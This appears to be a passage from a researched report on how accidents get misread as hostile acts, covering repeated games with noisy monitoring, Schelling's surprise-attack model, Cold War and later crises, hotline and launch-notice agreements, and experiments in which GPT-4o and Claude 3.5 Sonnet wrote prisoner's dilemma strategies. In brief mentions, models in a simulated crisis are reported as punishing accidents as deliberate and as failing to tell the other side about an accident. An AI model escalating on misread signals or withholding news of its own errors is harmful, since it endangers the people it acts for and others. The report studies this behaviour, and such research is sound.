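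An agent that punishes a probable accident may be reasoning correctly, so retaliation alone does not show that it failed to consider that possibility. Better evidence would be the probability it assigned to an accident before acting, and whether it resumed cooperating on schedule.

This argument justifies only some punishments. The firms all expect the price war and know when it will end, whereas Harrow's agent had no such understanding with Avon's. The firms also know that nobody cheated, so their example does not justify punishment by an agent that mistakes an accident for a deliberate act, as the models in Payne's crisis simulation did. Green and Porter call their assumptions quite restrictive. For instance, the firms must all see the same signal and cannot single out a suspect for punishment.

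### Public and private signals

In games with imperfect monitoring, players see only a noisy signal of each other's actions. The monitoring is public if everyone sees the same signal, such as a market price, and private if each player sees their own.

Under public monitoring, players can cooperate despite errors. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome the game can produce, provided every player gets at least as much as it could secure on its own. In the glove game, that minimum is 1 point a week. Averages close to 3 each are therefore possible, but so are averages close to 1, and the theorem does not predict which will occur.

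Its central condition is that the signal must help to show who deviated. A shortage does not, because it is equally likely whichever hospital ordered too much. Both hospitals must then be punished, and neither gains the points the other loses. If the wholesaler published each hospital's orders, even with occasional errors, the hospitals could punish only the suspect. The other hospital would gain from the punishment, as a player does when a contrite opponent atones, so the pair would lose less in total.

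Public signals are less useful in large groups. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers signals so noisy that they reveal very little about any one player's action. Players must then act in every round almost as they would in a game played once. If 1,000 hospitals shared a wholesaler, one double order would barely change the chance of a shortage, so punishing shortages would not deter anyone.

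Private monitoring creates a problem even for two players. Suppose each hospital gets its own notice of whether the other kept to the agreement, and each notice is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Both cooperate, but Avon receives a notice that Harrow defected. There is a 90% chance that Harrow was correctly notified that Avon cooperated, so Harrow would probably see punishment as an unprovoked attack. Avon would do better to ignore the notice, but if both hospitals ignore notices of defection, cheating has no consequences and the agreement breaks down. If the signal were public, Avon would know that Harrow had seen the same notice and expected the punishment.

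*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) says that a general folk theorem under private monitoring took a long time to find mainly because of this lack of a common signal. Kandori and Matsushima proved one in 1998 for players who can exchange messages, which lets them combine what they saw into a shared account. Sugaya later proved one that doesn't need messages. These theorems show that suitable strategies exist, but an agent would still have to find them, and its partner would have to choose matching ones.

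*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies games in which players see only their neighbors' moves and can send messages only to their neighbors. In these games, a folk theorem holds if and only if removing any single player would leave the network connected. This is probably because a player who is the only link between two groups could suppress reports of its own cheating.

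### How one misreading divides a group

Private signals can also split a larger group. Many groups rely on indirect reciprocity, in which members help those with a good reputation even if they expect no help from them in return. Suppose several hospitals lend each other gloves, and each keeps its own list of good and bad members. A hospital gets a bad reputation for refusing a loan to a good member, but not for refusing one to a bad member. Then one hospital, Harrow, mistakes a loan made by another, Avon, for a refusal.

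1. Harrow lists Avon as bad, while everyone else still considers Avon good.
2. Avon asks Harrow for a loan, and Harrow refuses. The others see Harrow refuse a good member and list Harrow as bad.
3. A third hospital, Kendal, refuses a loan to Harrow. The others approve, but Harrow considers itself good and now lists Kendal as bad too.

All three hospitals have followed the rule, and they now disagree about who broke it.

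Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, simulated the "leading eight", a set of norms that sustain cooperation when everyone has the same opinion of each member. In one simulation, a third of the 90 players followed one of these norms, a third always cooperated and a third always defected. Observers misread 5% of the actions they saw. Followers of the norm judged each other bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate, because early disagreements led to further ones.

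Forgiveness helps two tit-for-tat players, but here it could increase misjudgments. When observers gave a good rating in 5% of the cases where the norm called for a bad one, the norm's followers judged each other bad 12.5% of the time, up from 11.6%, and judged defectors good 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%. An observer who rates a defector good may then condemn other members for refusing to help that defector. Keeping the strict ratings but occasionally helping a member with a bad one worked slightly better, with followers judging each other bad 10.9% of the time. Even so, Schmid and colleagues did not see high levels of cooperation evolve under noise.

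Researchers understand public reputations better than private ones. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* gives a full account of which norms are stable despite errors when everyone shares the same assessment. Research on private assessment relied mainly on simulations before Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, developed a mathematical theory of how such reputations change in a large population. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, the leading eight norms recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, depending largely on how each norm judges a good member who helps a bad one.

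A shared record that is sometimes wrong may therefore serve a group better than private records that are more accurate. If the wholesaler's list wrongly shows that Avon refused a loan, every hospital will misjudge Avon, but they will still agree on which hospitals may refuse loans to which others.

### Fear of being misread

Others can also misjudge an agent's motives even when they see its actions correctly. Avon might store 400 extra cases to guard against a failed delivery, and Harrow might think it is trying to corner the supply. In international relations, this problem is called the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but such a fleet inevitably threatened any country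 with a coast, trade or colonies. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals can still go to war.

Jervis also describes hunters who all want to catch a stag together, but each might leave to chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. A hunter who voices his doubts gives the others more reason to leave, because they now expect him to leave. By the same logic, Harrow's accusation could have damaged the glove agreement even without the retaliation that followed.

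The danger is smaller when a party can survive being cheated, because it does not have to react to the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. A reserve of gloves would likewise let Harrow wait for a second defection, when the probability of hostility is 81%, compared with 32% after the first. But Avon may find Harrow's reserve as alarming as Harrow found Avon's.

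In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of attack can increase the other's when both are rational. In his best-known example, a householder with a gun comes face to face with an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

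In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) sets the value of peace at 1 for each side and that of a simultaneous attack at 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Each side also has a probability P of attacking when it should not, for example because someone launches its forces by mistake. A side that attacks gets h(1 − P) on average, and a side that waits gets (1 − P) − hP. Waiting is better as long as

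P < 1 − h.

If h is 0.5, the limit is 50%. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake and both know this. Neither has reason to strike first, and each can work out that the other has no reason either, so their fears do not add to the original risk. But if P exceeds the limit for even one side, both attack. Peace is more fragile when surprise is more valuable, because the limit is lower. If h is 0.9, it is only 10%.

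Fears do build on each other when they make mistakes more likely. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar more nervous too. A warning system can have the same effect without any nervousness. It may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse, and reducing one error generally increases the other. A side that fears an attack will make its system more sensitive, which causes more false alarms. Any of these could set off a mistaken attack, so the other side has more to fear.

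Suppose each side's probability of a mistaken attack is 2% plus half the other side's probability. Both probabilities then settle at 4%. If the multiplier is nine tenths instead of half, they settle at 20%. Schelling shows that such a process is stable only if the product of the two sides' multipliers is less than 1.

Both sides would often be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them would be hard to check because neither side can see how much evidence the other will require before it acts. Schelling therefore suggests that a side may benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Avon could similarly let Harrow's agent look up the stock in Avon's storeroom.

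### What an agent needs to know

An agent needs to estimate the error rate, but a partner's record of moves may not be enough. A partner whose orders fail by accident 10% of the time can leave the same record as one that cheats 10% of the time. The agent's own log of failed requests could help, as could data on how often the same ordering software fails for other buyers.

An agent also needs to know what each side saw. On the Monday when Harrow ordered all 400 cases in response to Avon's duplicated order, Avon's agent did not know about the duplicate. If it had thought Harrow 5% likely to be hostile, it would now put the probability at 32%. But after seeing two orders, a friendly Harrow that plays tit-for-tat would defect 90% of the time, as often as a hostile one. So if Avon's agent had counted the cases in its storeroom and known that Harrow had seen two orders, it would have learned nothing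 about Harrow's intentions from the retaliation, and its estimate would have stayed at 5%.

Finally, Avon's agent needs to know whether Harrow knows that the duplicate was an accident. Unless the two have agreed to punish accidents as well, a friendly Harrow has no reason to retaliate if Avon has explained what happened and Harrow believes it. An order for 400 cases would then be evidence of hostility again, and the probability of hostility would rise to 32%.

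## Historical crises in which accidents were misread

Governments have faced Harrow's problem with aircraft and missiles. They had to decide whether a hostile-looking act was deliberate, sometimes within minutes and usually without knowing what the other side had seen. Four such crises show how people coped when a wrong guess could start or widen a war.

### Three kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Escalation is deliberate when a side crosses the threshold knowingly, as the United States did when it sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi in 1972. It is inadvertent when a side acts intentionally but does not realize that the other will see the act as crossing a threshold. It is accidental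 when the act itself is a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target or straying over a border.

In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) argues that conventional war between nuclear-armed states could create pressure to use nuclear weapons even if nobody wanted that and nothing malfunctioned. In an example he worked out in the 1980s, as summarized by RAND, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defense radars and hunted missile-carrying submarines in the Arctic during a European war. Soviet leaders might have concluded that they were losing both their warning of a nuclear attack and their ability to answer one, and used their nuclear weapons while they still could. NATO's forces carry out every order as intended in this example, so making them more reliable would not remove the danger.

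An adversary's red line can be hard to identify even decades later. China entered the Korean War in late 1950 as United Nations forces advanced through North Korea. China had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly. Historians long assumed that the advance toward the Yalu River, on China's border, provoked the intervention. RAND cites later research in Chinese records suggesting that the red line was the 38th parallel, much farther south.

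Accidents have also widened a war. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and RAND considers the Berlin raid one reason for Germany's bombing campaign against British cities.

Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot deter a side that does not know it is about to cross a line. That side needs to learn where the line is. Preventing accidents requires training, clear rules and control over one's own forces.

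RAND counts failures of discipline as accidents too, so whether an act is an accident depends on whose choice we consider. If a local commander fires without permission, the act is deliberate for the commander and accidental for the government. RAND's category is also broader than execution error, because it includes cases where a crew hits what it aimed at but has misidentified the target.

### Seeing a plan behind the other side's accidents

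In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis proposes that people overestimate how tightly the other side controls and coordinates its members' actions. They know about the quarrels, misunderstandings and ignored instructions on their own side but see only the other side's final act, so they look for a plan that explains it. Jervis notes that unions and employers make this mistake about each other, as do the two parties in the US House of Representatives.

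In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. As a result, each thought the other's policy was hostile, while considering its own friendly. In terms of the four tests, the governments failed to notice their own errors, which made them worse at reading the other side.

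Britain and Germany had a similar problem when they tried to limit their bombing early in the Second World War. According to Jervis, neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither understood what its own raids looked like from the ground. Each also assumed that its reasons for apparent exceptions to these limits were obvious to the other.

Jervis offers these as hypotheses and supports them with historical examples and some psychological experiments. He does not measure how often leaders make such mistakes. He also points out that suspicion can be a sensible policy even if it is usually wrong, because trusting a real enemy may do more harm than an unnecessary quarrel.

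### Two spy planes on October 27, 1962

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, blockaded the island and prepared to invade. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, two American U-2 spy planes got into trouble thousands of miles apart.

Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole that could reveal Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon Washington time he flew into Soviet airspace. Drawing on Michael Dobbs's research for his book *One Minute to Midnight*, the National Security Archive (2008) reports that Soviet fighters took off from two bases but could not shoot him down, and that the US Air Force sent up two fighters with nuclear warheads to meet him.

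American listening posts could follow Maultsby's route by intercepting Soviet air-defense messages. That ability was secret, so the Air Force did not share the information with him. Instead, navigators told him to turn until he could see Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned of the flight at 1:41 p.m. and told President Kennedy four minutes later. By then Maultsby had left Soviet airspace, where he had spent about an hour and a quarter. Kennedy could not have explained the flight if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had asked about it during that time.

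The next day, in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev asked whether the flight was a provocation and warned that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. He also recalled that a U-2 had crossed the Soviet border near Sakhalin two months earlier, a violation that Washington had blamed on poor weather. He agreed that the weather had been poor, but argued that it could not have carried the plane across the border unless the pilot had orders to fly nearby. He concluded that the Pentagon knew about such violations.

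His argument was partly sound. The navigational error was an accident, but flying near the border was a choice that made such accidents more likely. An excuse is also less convincing the second time. Kennedy replied within hours, explaining the sampling mission, admitting a serious navigational error, expressing regret and promising precautions (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). McNamara had already canceled the sampling flights and recalled a second plane on its way to the Pole.

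The other U-2 was photographing Cuba when a Soviet missile shot it down and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island gave the order. One of them, Leonid Garbuz, later recalled that they feared the plane had photographed their missile positions (National Security Archive, 2008). They could not find their commander and had no time to reach Moscow. The commander had asked the defense minister more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes but had received no answer, so the generals took responsibility themselves. The defense minister, Malinovsky (1962), reported the shooting to Khrushchev in a letter the next morning.

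Kennedy's advisers saw a decision by Moscow. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, a record of their meetings, show Kennedy asking, "This is much of an escalation by them, isn't it?" McNamara agreed. Another adviser thought that undisciplined Cubans might fire an anti-aircraft gun on their own, but that "to have a SAM-site and a Russian crew fire is not any accident". (SAM stands for surface-to-air missile.)

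A few hours earlier, Kennedy had reacted differently to the news about Maultsby. According to HistoryNet, he said, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." He immediately recognized poor coordination in his own forces but did not suggest that it explained the Soviet missile. Jervis described this asymmetry six years later.

Still, the advisers had some reason to suspect a plan. Khrushchev had sent a second letter with tougher terms that morning, and on the same day gunners in Cuba had fired at low-flying American planes and Anderson had been shot down. But the gunners were Cuban, as the National Security Archive (2022) notes, and the Soviet generals had acted without Moscow's approval. The three hostile signs coincided partly because everyone in Cuba expected an American attack. The evening before, Fidel Castro had persuaded the Soviet generals to switch on their air-defense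 radars. Treating the three signs as independent evidence of one Soviet decision would have made that decision look far more likely than it was.

The Executive Committee discussed destroying the missile site at dawn. By nine that evening, Kennedy had decided that if the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes the next day, he would have the missile sites bombed once he knew the results of the United Nations' talks with the Soviets, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Game theorists call it leniency when a player does not retaliate against a first defection, and here it let Kennedy wait for a second observation.

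Kennedy also used the incident to put pressure on Moscow. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that night that the military wanted to answer fire with fire and that the government would have to do so. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy held back while his advisers still believed that Moscow had escalated, so his restraint did not depend on reading the incident correctly.

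### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military planes also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The missiles hit the aircraft the captain had ordered shot down, so this was an error of perception, not execution.

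Rear Admiral Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings. The report and the reviews that senior officers attached to it show how the mistake grew:

1. A sailor checked the plane's identification signal while his equipment was still set to the area around the airfield. It picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft, and he announced an F-14.
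2. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, flew three or four miles from the center of its air corridor and did not answer repeated radio warnings.
3. A second sailor reported several times that the plane was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. His own display would have shown it climbing.
4. The officer advising the captain passed these reports on without checking the display in front of him.

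Seven minutes passed between the first detection of the plane and the decision to fire. The captain knew about the plane for about four of those minutes, was busy with the gunboats for most of that time, and had less than a minute to make the final decision. Navy medical experts suggested that the second sailor's error was a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that does not fit.

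Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain in his review. He argued that an attacker might also fly in a civilian corridor or send a civilian signal, so neither fact showed that the plane was harmless. He was right, but a sign that fits an attacker and an airliner equally well should not change the probability of an attack. Jervis made the same point about evidence that fits two theories. Whether the plane was climbing or descending was one of the few facts that could have helped to distinguish an attacker from an airliner.

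Invented numbers can illustrate how much that error may have mattered. Suppose the captain thought an attack was 50% likely, and that an attacker was four times as likely as an airliner to descend toward the ship, while an airliner was four times as likely as an attacker to climb. The false report of a descent would have raised the probability of an attack to 80%, whereas a correct report of a climb would have lowered it to 20%. Three other crew members also believed that the plane was descending, though the investigation could not establish that they had concluded this independently. If the captain had treated all four reports as independent observations, the probability would have risen to 99.6%.

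The reviewers disagreed about the effect of the altitude reports. Crowe thought it unlikely that they were decisive. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

An earlier mistake had made the crew more ready to fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi plane hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and Iraq called the attack an error. The Navy then made clear to its commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Like the more sensitive warning systems that Schelling described, the new rules made a missed attack less likely and a false alarm more likely.

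Washington admitted the same day that it had shot down an airliner, but it got important facts wrong. Crowe said that the plane had been diving and was outside its usual corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. The Pentagon corrected the account at a news conference in August, where Crowe said that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In effect, the captain required proof that the plane was not attacking, though its pilot may not have known that anyone suspected it was.

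Iran called the shooting a "barbaric massacre", according to *U.S. warship downs Iranian passenger jet*. But it did not attack American forces, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think Iranian leaders took the shooting as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war against them. If so, misreading the mistake as a deliberate act helped to end the war.

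### A research rocket and a stray missile

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket flew as planned, but a Russian early-warning radar station detected it, and the rocket's path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. One fear was that a single warhead might explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack.

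The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase lets Russian leaders confer and authorize a nuclear launch. Within minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was, and some doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a nuclear launch. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the rocket weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

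The Indian case is almost the reverse, because the launch was the mistake. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which crossed the border, flew through Pakistani airspace for nearly four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it but could not have known during the flight that it was unarmed.

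Pakistan announced the incident the next evening and demanded an explanation, but did not call it an attack. According to later press reports, its forces had prepared to fire a similar missile but held off because something about the launch looked wrong. India admitted the accidental launch on March 11 and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. This first official explanation was inaccurate, as in the *Vincennes* case. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had not followed procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them.

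### What the cases have in common

The table lists the two U-2 flights separately.

| Incident | What was intended and what happened | How the other side read it | Time available | When an explanation came | What limited escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 over the Soviet Union, 1962 | Air-sampling flight strayed across the border | Possible provocation or bomber | About 75 minutes | The next day | Soviet fighters failed to reach it, and it left |
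| U-2 over Cuba, 1962 | Moscow had not answered requests to fire; local generals fired | Deliberate escalation by Moscow | At least overnight | Decades later | Kennedy waited, and a deal followed |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Scheduled flight; a warship shot it down as a fighter | Crew saw an attack; Iran saw a massacre | Under one minute for the final decision | Same day, with errors corrected in August | Nothing stopped the firing; Iran did not strike back |
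| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Research flight went as planned | Possible submarine missile | A few minutes | Weeks before, but the radar crew did not get it | Tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Maintenance ended in an accidental launch | A missile of unknown purpose | Nearly four minutes in Pakistani airspace | Two days later | No warhead, no deaths, and Pakistan waited |

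In all five incidents, decision-makers received no explanation while they were deciding how to respond. Reporting one's own errors can still prevent a quarrel from continuing afterward. But in the first minutes or hours, safety depended on how the other side interpreted the act and whether it could risk waiting.

Only the crew of the *Vincennes* fired on a false alarm, but Russian leaders in 1995 also had only minutes to decide, so time alone does not explain the difference. The *Vincennes* was already in a fight, intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and its captain believed he would soon lose the chance to defend his ship. In 1995, Russia's relations with the West were fairly good, and a single rocket would have been an odd way to start a nuclear war. This is consistent with the earlier formula, which implies that an observer who already expects hostility is unlikely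 to interpret even a plausible accident as one.

The incidents also differ in what a second observation could add. Pakistan could look at the wreckage, and Kennedy could see whether anyone fired again. Waiting was risky for the captain of the *Vincennes*, but he could safely have gotten better information by having someone check a display, which would have taken seconds.

### Hotlines, rules at sea and launch notices

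In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no direct line. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy replied based on a radio broadcast of the offer because the official text had not arrived. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which was a teleprinter link. A hotline lets a government send an explanation faster, but it does not help if the government has not yet learned of its own mistake. Kennedy did not know about Maultsby's flight over the Soviet Union while it was happening.

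A 1971 agreement partly addressed that gap. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory toward the other country.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 works differently, because it limits what ships and aircraft may do. American and Soviet crews were not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. They had to use agreed signals when maneuvering close together, and the two navies met every year to discuss incidents. Such rules remove many harmless acts that look hostile. They also make the remaining hostile-looking acts more informative, because an aimed gun is a more serious warning when both navies have agreed not to aim guns at each other for practice.

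The United States had no such agreement with Iran. It had issued a notice in 1987 telling aircraft in the Gulf to be ready to identify themselves on certain radio frequencies. The crew of the *Vincennes* relied on this notice and found the airliner's silence suspicious. Crowe blamed the airliner for not monitoring the emergency frequency. But silence shows hostile intent only if the pilot heard the warning and understood that it was meant for him, and the crew could not tell whether he had.

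In 1988, Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles, including those from submarines. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, so a radar crew can check what it sees against the plan. The agreement did not cover Norway's research rocket, but Norway sent a notice anyway. The Russian government received it but did not pass it on to the radar crew. Jervis had warned that messages between states may be misunderstood if only part of a government knows the relevant facts. A sender therefore cannot assume that a notice received by another government has reached everyone who needs it. Asking the radar crew's command to confirm receipt would have shown whether the notice had reached it.

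India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The agreement did not cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give advance notice of an accidental launch. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to report the accident. An AI agent that can send messages may likewise fail to tell the other side about an accident, as the models in Payne's simulated crisis did.

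### How much four crises can show

People remember famous incidents partly because someone misread them. When officials correctly recognize a stray plane as a mistake, there may be little record of it outside archives. RAND cites Scott Sagan's work on accidents with American nuclear forces during the Cold War, none of which escalated out of control. To estimate how often people misread such accidents, we would need a count of all of them, including those that officials read correctly, and these four crises don't provide one.

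We also cannot infer from these incidents that the danger was small. Four of the five incidents in the table involved nuclear-armed states on both sides. Even if each of those four had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of avoiding war in all of them. The record is also biased, because a crisis that ended in a large nuclear war might leave nobody to study it.

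The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, however, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have broken out without leaders' authorization. This usefully corrects the idea that one accident can start a war by itself. But it does not rule out the misreading Jervis described, because a leader who mistakes an accident for an attack may then authorize a war. The mistaken raid on London in 1940 led to further bombing in this way, through deliberate decisions, although the war had already begun.

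We know that the plane was an airliner and that the rocket carried scientific instruments, so every sign that they were not hostile looks obvious in hindsight. But the people involved saw those signs mixed with many others. Their later accounts can also be wrong. An Air Force general recalled in 1975 that McNamara, on hearing of Maultsby's flight, shouted that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not yet exist.

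Official reports can be more precise, but the people who write them may have something to defend. Crowe's review put the main blame on Iran and did not mention that the *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters when it fired, a fact he acknowledged publicly in 1992. The ship's data tapes are better evidence of the airliner's path, because they recorded its altitude before anyone had to justify the decision to fire.

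## Experiments: people and language models in repeated games with errors

Unlike historians of crises, researchers who run a laboratory game can choose the error rate, know which moves were accidents and repeat the game hundreds of times. They can also have people and language models play nearly the same game. But the stakes are only a few dollars or points, so these games are weak evidence of how anyone would act in an emergency.

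### How people play when they know that moves can fail

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the main version, the computer flipped each move with a probability of 1/8. Players knew both probabilities. The computer also told them when it had flipped one of their own moves, information that Avon's agent lacked about its duplicated order. But it showed them the partner's move only after any flip, so they could not tell whether the partner had intended it.

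A player who cooperated gave up 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. When the partner got 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. With the larger amounts, cooperating could be worthwhile, and people cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds.

In these more rewarding games, people were often lenient, cooperating in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with only 13% to 42% in games without errors. Without errors, every move is the one the player chose, so the lower figures measure how often people let a deliberate defection pass. The two sets of games therefore differ in whether people can see intentions or only outcomes, but they also differ in other ways. Some of the error-free figures come from earlier experiments in which games lasted only two or four rounds on average,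 leaving less time to benefit from restoring cooperation. A cleaner test would keep the errors and also show the partner's intended moves.

The leniency made sense as a judgment about the partner. Suppose that one partner in four always means to defect and the others always mean to cooperate. At an error rate of 1/8, each move changes the odds that the partner is hostile by a factor of 7. A partner who cooperates twice and then defects has a less than 5% chance of being hostile. If the defection comes in the first round, the chance is 70%.

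Few people played tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. In the most common cooperative strategies, players waited for a second defection before punishing, and some then returned to cooperation after one or two rounds. Others waited for two or three defections and then defected for the rest of the game. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 65% of players looked back more than one round when errors were possible, compared with 28% when they were not.

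People were less generous after they had retaliated. They then returned to cooperation in 18% to 33% of cases in games with errors, compared with 6% to 28% in games without errors, and those ranges overlap. Cooperation also fell when errors became frequent enough. In the game with the largest reward for cooperation, people cooperated in 78% of rounds without errors, 82% at an error rate of 1/16, and 59% at 1/8.

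The averages hide large differences between people. In every version of the game, a substantial number seem to have always defected, although this strategy did poorly in the versions where most others were willing to cooperate. The players also divided money with a stranger in a separate task and answered questions about their motives. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that leniency came mainly from strategic thinking and not from kindness, so a language model would not need to be kind to be as lenient as people.

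### Strategies that two models wrote in advance

Willis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, to write complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. A written strategy also lets a user check how an agent will behave before deploying it.

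For each of three prompts, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The default prompt described the game directly. The second asked the model to criticize its strategy and rewrite it. The third began with a realistic situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and avoided the language of game theory until the model had a plan. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies, including Claude's, into computer code.

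The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs of the glove game. In the version with errors, each player's move had a 10% chance of flipping. The table shows how much two cooperative strategies by the same model earned per round when they played each other.

| Model and prompt | Without errors | With 10% errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 0.38 |
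| GPT-4o, realistic situation | 2.82 | 2.74 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 2.07 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, realistic situation | 2.64 | 2.51 | 0.13 |

GPT-4o's default strategies did about as well as win-stay, lose-shift, which earns 2.60 at this error rate. Its strategies for realistic situations matched generous tit-for-tat at 2.74. Claude's default strategies earned less than 2.25, which is the average both for two tit-for-tat players and for two players who toss coins.

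Players can score below the coin-tossers only if they often defect together. Willis and colleagues estimate that the Claude pairs did so in about half of all rounds. That estimate is a little too high. With one move in ten flipped, the two players' moves must differ in at least 18% of rounds, so an average score of 2.07 is possible only if they defected together in at most 42%. Very long punishments could produce such a score. Two players who both intend to defect in every round average 1.29. If a little under half of the pairs had ended up doing this and the rest had played as well as generous tit-for-tat, the overall average would have been 2.07.

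Claude's strategies also often compared the two players' running totals, which GPT-4o's did not. This may have made matters worse, because one accidental defection puts a player 5 points ahead, and an opponent whose strategy is to defect until it has caught up will retaliate for the accident.

The realistic situations helped Claude a lot. Its strategies lost only 0.13 points to errors, close to the 0.11 lost by two players who always intend to cooperate. Willis and colleagues suggest that thinking about a real situation helped Claude understand that hostile-looking behavior could be accidental. But they note that the three attitudes became hard to tell apart, which they take as a sign that the model had difficulty understanding intentions. The realistic prompt may simply have produced milder strategies. Aggressive strategies earned 2.42 against Claude's cooperative ones under this prompt,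 compared with 1.45 under the default prompt, though they were also milder.

The paper does not state whether the prompts mentioned errors. It describes only one set of strategies for each prompt and attitude, which suggests that the same code played both versions of the game. If the prompts did not mention errors, Claude's low scores show that its strategies were fragile but not that it reasoned badly about errors.

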